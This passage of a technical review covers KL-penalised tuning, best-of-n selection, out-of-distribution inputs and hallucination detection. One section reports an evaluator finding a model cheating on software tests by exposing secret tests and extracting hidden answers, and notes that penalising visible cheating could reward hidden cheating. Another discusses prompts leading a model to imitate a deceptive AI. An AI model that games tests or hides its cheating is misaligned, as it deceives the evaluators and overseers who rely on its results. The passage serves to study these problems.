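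For example, suppose 40% of the original model's books are fantasy, and the reward is 1 for fantasy and 0 otherwise. With β at 1, tuning multiplies the odds of fantasy by e, or about 2.7, which raises fantasy's share to 64%. With β at 0.5 the share is 83%, and with β at 0.1 it is 99.99%. Tuning multiplies the probability of every fantasy novel by the same factor, so their relative proportions stay the same. A reader who expected to enjoy 70% of the original model's fantasy novels can therefore expect to enjoy 70% of the tuned model's, so the two remain synchronised.

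### When tuning amounts to conditioning

Conditioning on success means keeping only the cases in which an answer succeeded. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer among those cases is

P(y | success) = p(y) × P(success | y) ÷ P(success)

This matches p_β only if exp(r(y)/β) equals P(success | y), so the reward must be β times the logarithm of the answer's chance of success. Adding the same constant to every reward makes no difference, because Z cancels it. Korbak and colleagues derive this for β = 1, using the log probability that a text is inoffensive as the reward.

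Other rewards give a different result. If one answer succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, conditioning on success multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 9. If the reward is the chance of success rather than its logarithm, tuning multiplies those odds by 2.2 when β is 1 and by about 3,000 when β is 0.1.

When the answer fully determines whether it succeeds, a reward of 0 for success and minus infinity for failure gives exact conditioning on success, whatever β is. A chatbot tuned this way never to swear would give zero probability to every text containing a curse and leave the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. Dymetman shows that a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure approaches the same result as β falls towards zero.

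These results describe the best possible q. Fan notes that common training methods only approximate this objective, and a network may be unable to represent the best q exactly.

### Training GPT-2 to write code that compiles

*Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment that compared conditioning with plain reward. The researchers trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on short functions in the programming language Python. Only 56% of the functions it then wrote would compile, meaning they had no syntax errors. The researchers tried three ways to raise that share.

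The first was a reward of 1 for code that compiled, with no penalty. The share of working code rose quickly, but most of the functions shrank to a single line. Standard measures of variety also improved, but this was misleading because very short functions contain little repetition.

The second reward was the probability the original model gave the function, or zero if the function didn't compile. This was meant to keep the tuned model close to the original. Instead, the tuned model got all its output to compile by writing one short function over and over.

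The KL penalty contains a term that this second reward lacks. We can split it as

−β × KL(q ‖ p) = β × average of log p(y) + β × entropy of q

The first part, like the second reward, favours answers to which the original model assigns high probability. A model can maximise it by giving one such answer every time, so only the entropy favours variety.

The third method fitted a network directly to the original model conditioned on compiling. This is closely related to maximising reward minus a KL penalty, but it minimises the divergence in the opposite direction. It raised the share of working code while keeping the original variety, although some functions still failed to compile and the average function became slightly shorter. Correct conditioning would also cause some shortening. If each line has a 5% chance of a syntax error, a one-line function compiles 95% of the time and a ten-line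 function only about 60%, so working functions are shorter on average than all functions.

### Effects that depend on more than the text

Johnston distinguishes features of the output, which a model fully determines, from effects in the world, which it can only influence. Whether code compiles is a feature of the output because it depends only on the code. Persuading someone with a book is an effect in the world, since the result depends partly on who reads it.

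Suppose an ordinary book persuades a reader 1% of the time, and one book in 10,000 is of a rare kind that persuades every reader. If a million books each have one reader, about 10,000 ordinary books and 100 rare ones will persuade their readers. So only about 1% of the books that persuaded someone are of the rare kind. The rest are ordinary books that happened to reach a receptive reader.

A developer can choose among several rewards for persuasion, with very different results:

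| Tuning | Share of the rare kind | Readers persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1% |
| Reward of β × log of the book's chance of persuading | 1% | 2% |
| Reward of 1 for each reader persuaded, β = 0.2 | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Reward of 1 for each reader persuaded, β = 0.1 | 67% | 67% |
| Reward of minus infinity for each reader not persuaded | 100% | 100% |

The second row shows exact conditioning, which reproduces the kinds of book that have persuaded people. It raises the success rate only to 2%, because the model can't also reproduce the receptive readers. In the last row, any book that could fail has an average reward of minus infinity, so only the rare kind is left. None of the tuned model's books would be ordinary, although someone who had studied persuasive books would expect 99% of them to be.

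In Johnston's version of the example, every book from the tuned model argues that the sky is blue. Such books are harmless and useless, but a book might also succeed every time through threats or deception. The calculation is the same in either case, because it depends on the rare kind of book succeeding and the original model giving it some probability.

Forecasts based on past successes remain accurate when nearly all of those successes come from texts that always succeed. Let F be the set of such texts, and let e be the share of successes that come from texts outside F. For any feature A of the text,

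P(A | success) = (1 − e) × P(A | F) + e × P(A | success, not F)

Every text in F succeeds, so learning that one of them succeeded changes nothing about its other features. Subtracting P(A | F) from both sides gives

P(A | success) − P(A | F) = e × [P(A | success, not F) − P(A | F)]

The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the two probabilities differ by at most e. If e is at most ε, the forecast is wrong by at most ε. (Johnston's post gives a limit of 2ε, which is correct but looser than necessary.) For compiling code, e is zero and the forecast is exact. If 98% of successes come from texts that always succeed, a forecast of any feature is off by at most 2 percentage points. In the persuasion example, e is 99%, so the limit is almost useless.

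### Drawing several answers and keeping the best

Best-of-n selection steers a model without further training. The model generates n answers, a scorer rates them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

If no two answers ever tie, the distance from the original model depends only on n. Rank every possible answer from 0 to 1 by the share of the original model's output that scores lower. A random draw has a rank u that is uniform between 0 and 1. The chance that all n draws fall below u is u^n, so the best one has density n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, taken over the best answers:

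KL = log n + (n − 1) × average of log u = log n − (n − 1)/n

since log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general this formula is an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound, and also shows that the selected answers score higher on average than the original model's.

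The table gives the formula's results for several values of n. The last column uses the book example again, with a scorer that always ranks the rare kind first.

| n | Upper bound on KL divergence | Average rank of the selected answer | Chance of selecting the rare kind of book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 bits | 80% | 0.04% |
| 16 | 2.6 bits | 94% | 0.16% |
| 100 | 5.2 bits | 99% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 11.8 bits | 99.99% | 63% |

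Ties reduce the divergence. If a scorer checks only whether GPT-2's functions compile, the best of four compiles 96% of the time, and the divergence is 0.62 bits instead of the 0.92 the formula gives. As n grows, the selected function approaches a random draw from the 56% of functions that compile. The divergence levels off at log₂(1/0.56), or 0.84 bits, while the formula's value keeps rising.

Best-of-n selection also limits how common any one kind of answer can become. An answer can win only if it is among the n draws, so selection multiplies its probability by at most n. If the original model produces some harmful answer once in a million draws, best-of-100 selection returns it at most once in 10,000 times, even if the scorer gives it the highest score. Tuning with a small β can multiply the probability of a rare answer by far more.

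### Loss of variety in reinforcement learning

Developers now train many models to reason by rewarding answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. According to Dymetman, some researchers argued in 2025 for dropping the KL penalty because it holds back long chains of reasoning.

Without the penalty, the objective doesn't reward variety among correct answers, so a model that always gives one correct solution scores the same as a model that gives many. Researchers measure the effect with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose an original model has a 30% chance of solving each of 90 problems on any attempt and no chance of solving another 10. Its pass@1 is 27%, but its pass@20 is about 90%. A tuned model that repeats the same answer on every attempt at a problem,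 and is right on 60 of the 100, scores 60% on both. The tuned model is better for someone who wants one answer, but someone who can check twenty should prefer the original. Dymetman cites several studies in which tuning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large k, sometimes below the original model's.

A penalty doesn't always prevent this. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that pass@k fell in models trained with or without the usual KL penalty. That penalty, KL(q ‖ p), averages over the tuned model's answers, so it rises little when answers disappear. If the tuned model drops answers that made up half of the original's output and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is only 1 bit. The reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ q), would be infinite. In the same experiments, penalizing KL(p ‖ q) preserved several styles of solution, while the usual penalty left only one.

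Dymetman argues that lowering β can make the problem worse when a network can't represent the ideal distribution exactly. In his example, the original model has five possible answers, three of them correct. Conditioning on correctness would give the distribution in the second row of the table, but the network can reach only one of the two compromises below it.

| | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Third correct answer | Wrong answers |
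|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 22% | 18% | 50% |
| Conditioned on correctness | 20% | 44% | 36% | 0% |
| Varied compromise | 19% | 41% | 33% | 7% |
| Narrow compromise | 5% | 5% | 88% | 2% |

The varied compromise is much closer to the conditioned distribution, but the narrow one is correct 98% of the time, compared with 93% for the varied one. The narrow one is also further from the original model, by 0.78 in natural-logarithm units. It therefore scores higher when its 0.05 gain in accuracy exceeds the added penalty of 0.78β, which happens when β is below about 0.064. A developer who lowers β to get closer to exact conditioning can end up with a model that repeats a single answer.

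Some loss of variety is harmless. In the table, conditioning on correctness lowers the entropy from 2.26 to 1.52 bits but keeps the three correct answers in the same proportions to each other. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes this kind of loss from changes in those proportions, and proposes penalising only the changes. On several sets of maths problems, this worked better than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength.

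The evidence on which penalty is best is mixed. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept declining without a penalty. Adding one preserved variety if the original model was already reasonably capable, but somewhat reduced accuracy during training. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) tested a model with only 1.7 billion parameters and found that the usual direction of the penalty did better on maths than the opposite one, probably because the latter kept more randomness than was useful. Published comparisons may also be less alike than they look, since *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that some common ways of programming the penalty don't change the model as intended.

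### High scores without the work

A reward depends on what the scorer detects, which may differ from what the developer wants. Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that a model trained to predict human preferences is only a stand-in for those preferences, and that a language model trained to score well on it can exploit its mistakes. They also cite two studies in which people's preferences often differed, with pairs of annotators agreeing on only 68% and 72% of comparisons.

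Even exact conditioning can lead to cheating when the task is hard. Suppose a model uses a trick to make a faulty program pass its tests once in 10,000 attempts. If it writes a correct program 10% of the time, only one passing program in a thousand uses the trick. If the task is so hard that it writes a correct program once in 100,000 attempts, about 91% of the passing programs use the trick. A KL penalty can't correct this, because the original model produces the trick ten times as often as a correct program.

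METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, detected cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

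The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
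| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and says that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges in its documentation that the model sometimes cheats. METR didn't describe how OpenAI trained the model, so the case illustrates how a model can exploit scorers but doesn't show that a weak KL penalty causes it to do so.

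METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was easy to see, since that suggests OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. It credits OpenAI partly for not training the model on what its written reasoning looks like. If developers penalised visible signs of cheating, they would be conditioning on "no one detected cheating", which fits both an honest model and one that hides its cheating well. METR therefore warns that it could become more concerned if future models appeared much better behaved. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says that it made no changes to its conclusions.)

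### Prompts that describe improbable situations

A user can also prompt for extraordinary work, for example by starting a paper and attributing it to a researcher far better than any alive. The model then writes the most probable continuation of that opening. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* gives an example in which a request for a lot of paperclips leads to someone buying them at a shop rather than to a machine that makes as many as possible.

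In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) prompted a version of GPT-3.5 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend). The model wrote that there was no single solution, which is what a real article with that title would probably say. When they labelled the text as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, the output was presented as a full solution but only described in general terms what one would contain.

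A prompt can establish that certain words appeared somewhere, but not that they are true. If 1,000 jokes and works of fiction claim to solve a problem for every real solution, a text that makes the claim has about a 0.1% chance of describing a real one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding further evidence, such as detailed reviews or reports in reliable newspapers. If each piece is independent and ten times as likely to accompany a real solution as a false claim, three pieces raise the chance to about 50%. They also suggest labelling training texts with their dates and web addresses, so that a user can specify a reliable source.

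They worry more that the most likely author of superhuman work may be another AI. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. The same could become true of research. Suppose AIs write 1% of papers, and one in a million AI papers meets some very high standard, compared with one in a billion human papers. AIs would then have written about 91% of the papers that meet the standard.

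If the predicted author is a deceptive AI, the text might contain a plan or argument designed to manipulate its readers. This can be dangerous even if the model is less capable than the AI it imitates, just as a person trying to act like a malicious superintelligence would be a bad adviser. The training data don't need to contain such an AI. The model only has to assign some probability to its existence, and a request for work that no human could produce raises that probability. Hubinger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, since it is another way to condition a model. With either method, conditioning on a one-in-a-million outcome moves the model about 20 bits from the original.

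One reply is that an AI author isn't necessarily deceptive. If one in a hundred AIs capable of such work were deceptive, the 91% chance of an AI author in the example would imply only a 0.9% chance of a deceptive one. The argument therefore depends heavily on what the model has learned about advanced AIs. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the danger is small if deceptive AIs are unlikely to exist, but point out that this makes the method safe only in a world that was already fairly safe.

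Their second possible reply is that a model asked for impossibly good research might infer a world in which the whole field is further ahead, with human researchers building on one another's work. The model has to weigh other explanations against this one, which limits how strange they can become. It may also give most of the probability to less dramatic explanations, such as that the text is fiction or a user's test prompt. The answer would then be useless but not dangerous.

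One proposal is to ask the model for work that humans could plausibly produce, in situations without advanced AIs. This lowers the probability that the model will imitate an AI author, but it can't give users results well beyond human ability.

It is also uncertain whether language models weigh explanations this carefully. Hubinger and colleagues report that one version of GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI, attributing it to someone called Sophia at the beginning and to "an AI writer" at the end. This could mean that the model had recognised its style as an AI's, but it had also gone through further training that may have taught it to call itself an AI.

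In other tests, the same version seemed to make much cruder inferences. It often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when their dates were after 2022, but it judged one article inauthentic if dated 2050 and authentic if dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July as authentic. These models are old, and newer ones may be more consistent. But a prompt dated 2100 is unlike anything in the training data, so even a model with very low log loss may not have learned to continue it reliably.

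## Inputs unlike the training data

A prompt dated 2100 is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the training data. The term covers three situations. A rare input is one that the training distribution seldom produces. An impossible input has zero probability under that distribution. An input can also look ordinary when the prior is misspecified because it gives zero probability to the input's cause.

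In the archive of handwritten digits, a 3 with an unusual flourish is rare but possible, and exact Bayesian reasoning handles it correctly. A photograph of a cat is impossible in the archive, so exact Bayesian reasoning gives no answer for it. A clerk who is certain that the archive contains no 8s has a misspecified prior. This causes no errors until an 8 appears, which the clerk will misread even by reasoning exactly from that prior.

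### Rare inputs

The posterior for a rare input is well defined, but a network may not have learned it, because rare inputs contribute almost nothing to the average log loss. In 2024 experiments, Müller and colleagues trained networks on small sets of points from functions with a single step up or down. They then gave a trained network points along lines, and moved the lines further apart to make the data less and less probable.

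The network's predictions stayed close to the exact posterior while the data were fairly probable. As the data became less probable, the network fell back on nearest-neighbour guesses, copying the value of the closest known point at each position. Such guesses can look sensible, but they ignore the information in the other points.

These networks trained on between 3 million and 26 million data sets each. If the prior produces a certain kind of data set once in a billion draws, the network has probably never trained on one. So a network may have learned as little about data sets with a tiny prior probability as about those with zero probability, even though the exact posterior treats the two very differently.

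Different networks sometimes make the same error on unfamiliar data. When Müller and colleagues tested the networks trained on flat waves and sloping lines, the eight best all made the waves too high as the slope increased. The researchers attribute this error to the network design.

### Impossible inputs

When an input has probability zero, Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero, so the posterior is undefined. A network can give any answer to such an input and still reach the lowest possible training loss. Its output depends on its design and on its random seed, the number that determines its starting weights and other random choices in training.

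Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks that differed only in their random seeds. The training data contained only two examples, the input 0 labeled as 0 and the input 1 labeled as 1. Every network classified both inputs correctly, but each behaved differently on inputs between 0 and 1.

The networks became much more predictable when the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs. With noise, any number could have come from either class, so a posterior exists everywhere:

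P(class 1 | x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−100(x − 0.5)))

It gives class 1 a probability of 50% at x = 0.5, 12% at 0.48 and about 1 in 22,000 at 0.4. Inputs near 0.5 are now possible but rare, since a 0 needs an error of five standard deviations to get there. The noise also determines the answer. An input of 0.4 now counts as a 0 with an error of 0.4, which is an assumption the researchers added to the original data.

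A network's design can also let it answer correctly on inputs that could never have appeared in its training data. If the network is built to give the same output for a shifted picture as for the original, it will recognise a digit in the corner of the page even if every training digit was in the centre.

Networks may behave more regularly on photographs and other inputs with many numbers. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often drift towards one constant answer as inputs become less familiar. This is roughly the best answer a network could give without using the input. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each label in the training data, so a network trained on the archive would drift towards giving a 14% chance of a 3 and a 6% chance of an 8.

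This pattern appeared in eight data sets of images and text. Unfamiliar inputs tended to produce weaker signals in the later layers, which respond mainly to patterns that occurred in training. The output then came mostly from constants that the network adds regardless of the input. These constants alone gave approximately the best answer possible if the network had to give the same answer to every input.

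Developers can choose a penalty for wrong answers that makes this fallback cautious. Kang and colleagues trained some networks to predict the reward for each choice, which was 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network that has fallen back on constants should abstain.

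The drift is a tendency with exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to cause an error. Kang and colleagues say they can't yet specify when to rely on it. The drift also concerns single predictions. A language model that fell back completely on constants would print common words in no particular order, so fluent answers to strange prompts must come from something else.

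### When no available explanation is right

Müller and colleagues illustrate misspecification with the 30% and 60% coins. Suppose a forecaster who allows only those two biases receives tosses from a fair coin. Since a head doubles the odds on the 60% coin and a tail multiplies them by 4/7, the logarithm of the odds changes on average by

½ ln 2 + ½ ln(4/7) = ½ ln(8/7) ≈ 0.067 per toss

The table covers the case where exactly half the tosses are heads. The last column is the expected extra log loss on the next toss, compared with a forecast of 50%.

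| Tosses so far | Odds on the 60% coin | Forecast of heads | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 45% | 0.007 bits |
| 10 | 2 to 1 | 49.8% | under 0.001 bits |
| 20 | 4 to 1 | 54% | 0.004 bits |
| 50 | 28 to 1 | 59% | 0.024 bits |
| 100 | 794 to 1 | 60% | 0.029 bits |

The forecast is almost perfect after 10 tosses because the errors of the two wrong explanations happen to nearly cancel. By 100 tosses it is worse than before the first toss, and the forecaster is more than 99.8% sure of a bias that the coin doesn't have. Real sequences vary, and in about 14% of runs of 100 fair tosses, so few heads come up that the odds favour the 30% coin instead.

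An error of 10 percentage points on a single toss can lead to a much larger error on other questions. The forecaster in the last row would give a probability of 99.8% that more than 550 of the next 1,000 tosses will be heads. For a fair coin, the true probability is about 0.07%.

In general, the posterior settles on the available explanation with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. For the fair coin, this divergence is 0.029 bits per toss for the 60% coin and 0.126 bits for the 30% coin. Evidence for the 60% coin accumulates at the difference, 0.096 bits per toss, which equals the 0.067 nats above. A theorem in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) shows that the posterior settles on the true task as examples accumulate, assuming the training distribution gives that task a probability above zero.

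Müller and colleagues found the same growing overconfidence when they applied a Gaussian process with a prior for smooth curves to a function with a sudden jump. At first, its 95% confidence interval mostly contained the jump. As they increased the number of data points from 10 to 400, the model became too confident in a curve that was too smooth.

Averaging over wrong explanations can fail even when some average of them would be right. Suppose the prior contains only functions with one step up or down, but the data rise and later fall. An equal mixture of one upward step and one downward step could fit the data perfectly. But each of those functions fits part of the data very badly, so neither gets much posterior weight. The exact posterior predicts a much flatter curve, and more data doesn't correct this.

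A network that approximates the posterior imperfectly can sometimes predict better than the exact posterior. In one example, the prior consisted of flat waves and straight lines, but the data came from a sloping wave. The exact posterior predicted well at first but settled on a wrong answer after many points, while the trained network continued to predict a sloping wave.

### Calculating a failure in advance

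If a network behaves like a Bayesian forecaster with a known prior, one can predict its failures by calculating how that forecaster would fail. Feder and Urbanke tested this on one of their transformers for paired values, which they had trained with a single code linking tokens to pairs. They shuffled the labels of all 64 tokens without giving the network any sign of the change.

Read with the old code, the two values no longer change independently. A forecaster who assumes that they do can learn how each value follows from its own previous value, but never how the two depend on each other. Even with unlimited data, its extra loss per token is

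H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

where U and V are the current pair of values as read with the old code, U′ and V′ are the next pair, and H is the entropy that remains once the values after the bar are known.

For one group of sources, a forecaster who knew the source would have an average loss of 3.11 bits per token. The forecaster with the wrong assumption eventually averages 5.34 bits, not much better than the 6 bits from guessing among 64 equally likely tokens. The predicted extra loss is therefore 2.237 bits. After 1,024 tokens, the extra loss was 2.309 bits for the transformer and 2.299 bits for exact Bayes, which was still approaching its limit.

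| Test | Predicted extra loss | Transformer's extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, more predictable sources | 2.237 bits | 2.309 bits |
| Shuffled labels, less predictable sources | 0.966 bits | 1.040 bits |
| A 40% coin, after training on 20% and 80% coins | 0.151 bits | 0.130 bits |
| A coin that changes from 20% to 80% halfway through 256 tosses, same training | 0.569 bits | 0.598 bits |
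| Two new probability tables in mid-sequence | 0.345 bits | 0.350 bits |

The last prediction is weaker than the others. After 256 tokens, Feder and Urbanke replaced the probability table for one or both of the values in each pair. For a Bayesian forecaster that treats the values separately, replacing both tables adds exactly twice as much loss as replacing one. The predicted 0.345 bits is twice the increase measured in the transformer for one new table, so the theory predicted only the doubling. Any forecaster that treated the two values separately and in the same way would pass this test, Bayesian or not.

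Switching to two new tables still added 0.35 bits per token to the forecaster's loss 768 tokens after the change. The forecaster treats the tables as fixed, so it keeps counting the old tokens as evidence. The same problem occurs with the changing coin. After 128 tosses at 20% and 128 at 80%, heads and tails are about equally common overall, so the forecaster can't distinguish between the two coins, even though every recent toss came from the 80% coin.

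The agreement also depended on sequence length and network size. On the more predictable shuffled sources, the two-layer transformer's loss after 32 tokens was 0.209 bits higher than that of exact Bayes. Four-layer transformers reduced this gap to about 0.06 bits.

### When good measurements rescue a wrong prior

More evidence can correct a prior that gives the truth too little weight, but not one that excludes it, like the two-coin forecaster's. In *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of this correction by reconstructing faces with a diffusion model trained on images of bedrooms. They also cut its denoising process to three steps, so it could generate only rough images on its own. Their method searches for starting noise that the model turns into an image fitting the measurement.

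In one task, they removed pixels at random from portraits and added noise to the rest. The bedroom model reached an accuracy of 32.8 decibels (PSNR), compared with 33.8 for a face model used in the same way. Training on bedrooms instead of faces therefore increased the squared error by roughly a quarter.

The bedroom model also had a higher PSNR than DPS with a full-strength face model, which reached 32.0 decibels. The two methods choose their answers differently, and PSNR penalises random draws, so the higher score doesn't mean that the bedroom model is a better prior for faces. DPS did better on LPIPS, a measure designed to match human judgements of similarity.

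Jia and colleagues explain the success partly with a theorem. They approximate the prior by M candidate images, each with a small spread around it, and assume that no candidate has more than C times the prior weight of another. If every wrong candidate fits the m measurements worse than the best one by at least δ per measurement, then

P(choosing a wrong candidate) ≤ C × M × e^(−δm)

For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels with 70% of the pixels missing, m is about 59,000. If there are a trillion candidates, C is 1,000 and δ is 0.001, the probability of choosing a wrong candidate is at most about 2 in 100 billion. For enlarging an image sixteenfold in each direction, m is only 768, and the bound is useless because it is far above 1.

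The assumption about C excludes a prior weight of zero, so the theorem covers a prior that makes faces too rare but not one that rules them out. The theorem also assumes that the best-fitting candidate is clearly better than the others. To check this, Jia and colleagues compared each damaged photograph with the other photographs in the same collection and found large gaps in fit. But a portrait with a slightly different mole would fit almost as well as the right one, so the comparison doesn't show that every detail is recoverable.

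They also found that nearby pixels are correlated to a similar degree in bedrooms and faces. In samples from both models, the correlation between pixels eight apart was between 0.74 and 0.81, whether the models used three steps or twenty. A model can therefore learn from bedrooms how to fill the small gaps between known pixels in a face.

This doesn't work for large gaps. Jia and colleagues cut a square out of photographs of churches, 60% as wide and high as the picture, and a model trained on faces filled it with something that looked like a face. The visible pixels were consistent with many ways of filling the square, so the model's prior determined which one it produced.

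### Training on many tasks

A finite set of training tasks also gives zero probability to every other task, yet networks can learn to solve new ones. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied this using linear regression. Each task had eight hidden weights, and each output was the sum of eight input numbers, each multiplied by its weight, plus noise. A transformer received up to 16 examples and had to predict each output from its inputs and the earlier examples.

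The researchers drew a fixed number of weight sets, trained the network only on tasks that used those sets, and compared it with two exact Bayesian forecasters. The first used a prior limited to the training tasks, which gives the lowest possible training loss. The second used a bell-curve prior over all possible weights, which is best for new tasks. This second forecaster is equivalent to ridge regression, a standard method.

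With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the forecaster who knew only those tasks, and did badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. Training on more examples of each task brought the transformer closer to the forecaster if the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and closer to ridge regression if it was above.

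The network therefore succeeded on new tasks because it failed to minimise its training loss. A perfect learner would have used the fact that only those thousands of weight sets ever occurred. The threshold rose with the size of the network and the number of weights in each task, and fell when the researchers penalised large network weights more strongly. So if the number of training tasks stays the same, a larger network is not necessarily better at new tasks.

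Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian because it departs from the posterior for the training tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds the same two strategies in three kinds of problem and describes both as Bayesian, one with a prior over the tasks seen in training and the other with a prior over the wider distribution those tasks came from. On this view, the network still averages over explanations, but with a broader prior than its training data strictly support.

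*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the transition persists when the training tasks are not spread evenly in all directions, and that it doesn't depend on which tasks are used for testing. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) found that generalization also depends on how much of the space of possible tasks the training covers. Treating each task as a direction from the centre of a sphere, the researchers trained networks on directions within a certain angle of one pole and tested them near the opposite pole. The networks succeeded only when that angle was above about 120 degrees, which would cover three quarters of the surface of an ordinary globe.

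Further training can also remove the general ability. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses artificial documents generated from a fixed number of topics. With enough topics, the general solution appears first and lasts longer the more topics there are, but a solution specialised to the training topics eventually replaces it. This seems to conflict with the finding that extra training helps above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues may have stopped training before specialisation began, but the two settings differ too much to be sure.

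### How far the results apply to language models

Nobody can write down the distribution behind a language model's training text, so it is often unclear whether a strange prompt is rare, impossible or produced by a cause the model cannot represent. Language models normally give every next token some probability, so no text is strictly impossible for them. In practice, it matters whether training included enough similar text. Müller and colleagues list a usable definition of support as an open problem.

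The coin arithmetic applies to any forecaster that weighs a fixed set of explanations of any size. A language model with no good explanation for a long document could become steadily more confident in a bad one. The measured thresholds are much less likely to apply to language models. The figure of 16,384 to 32,768 tasks comes from one network and one kind of regression, and no one knows how to count the tasks in a collection of web pages.

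More parameters don't necessarily remove a weakness. Dalal and colleagues' network had failed on symbols with changing meanings, and enlarging it from 2.8 million to 316 million parameters reduced its error only from 1.28 to 1.17 bits. Learning the arithmetic didn't help either. A network with 25 million parameters, trained on ordinary numbers, came within 0.008 bits of the exact uncertainty on numbers but was off by 1.42 bits on the symbols.

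Their tests of leading language models are the most relevant to large systems. The models' probabilities moved in the right direction but were far from exact, so the tests support using Bayesian reasoning to predict which way a large model's answers will move, but not by how much.

Feder and Urbanke draw four predictions about language models from four of their tests. From the tests with shuffled labels and a change in mid-sequence, they predict that a wrong assumption should keep making a model's predictions worse however long the prompt is, and that a model should adapt slowly when a text changes character partway through. They haven't tested any of the four predictions on a language model, and their largest network had 26 million parameters. They also expect the match with Bayes to break down when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources, and text from the web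 may well not be.

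## How to tell whether an answer can be trusted

Users of commercial language models can't inspect the training data, so they usually can't tell whether their question resembles anything in it. They can still test the answer. A measurement, a program run or a formal proof checks it directly, but most tests measure how the model behaved on other attempts or other questions, and their results apply only if the new case resembles the old ones.

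### Asking again and comparing meanings

The simplest check is to ask the same question several times. If a model is guessing a stranger's birthday, the date will change from one answer to the next. If the model has learned the birthday, only the wording should change.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore compare meanings instead of words. They draw ten answers and put two in the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. They then calculate the entropy of the groups:

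semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) × log p(group)

where p(group) is the probability of that meaning, which the share of the ten answers in the group can approximate. Ten different dates give 3.3 bits, and ten wordings of one date give zero. If seven answers give one date, two give another and one gives a third, the result is 1.2 bits. A user can then distrust any answer whose entropy is above a chosen limit.

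Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Semantic entropy reached 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on wording. A classifier trained to recognise errors from the model's internal activity also reached 0.69, and did worse when it was trained on a different question set from the one it was tested on.

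The method sometimes raises false alarms. In one test, some answers gave the exact date a television service launched and others gave only the year. The program put them in different groups, so a correct answer looked uncertain. The method also makes sense only for questions with one right answer, since repeated requests for a fantasy novel, for example, should produce different novels.

The main weakness of checking whether repeated answers agree is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. A clerk who is certain that the archive contains no 8s will read a smudged 8 as a 3 each time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 further answers to each question a model had got wrong, and separated the errors it repeated every time from those that varied. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for varying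 errors but 0.36 to 0.54 for repeated ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better on repeated errors, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75.

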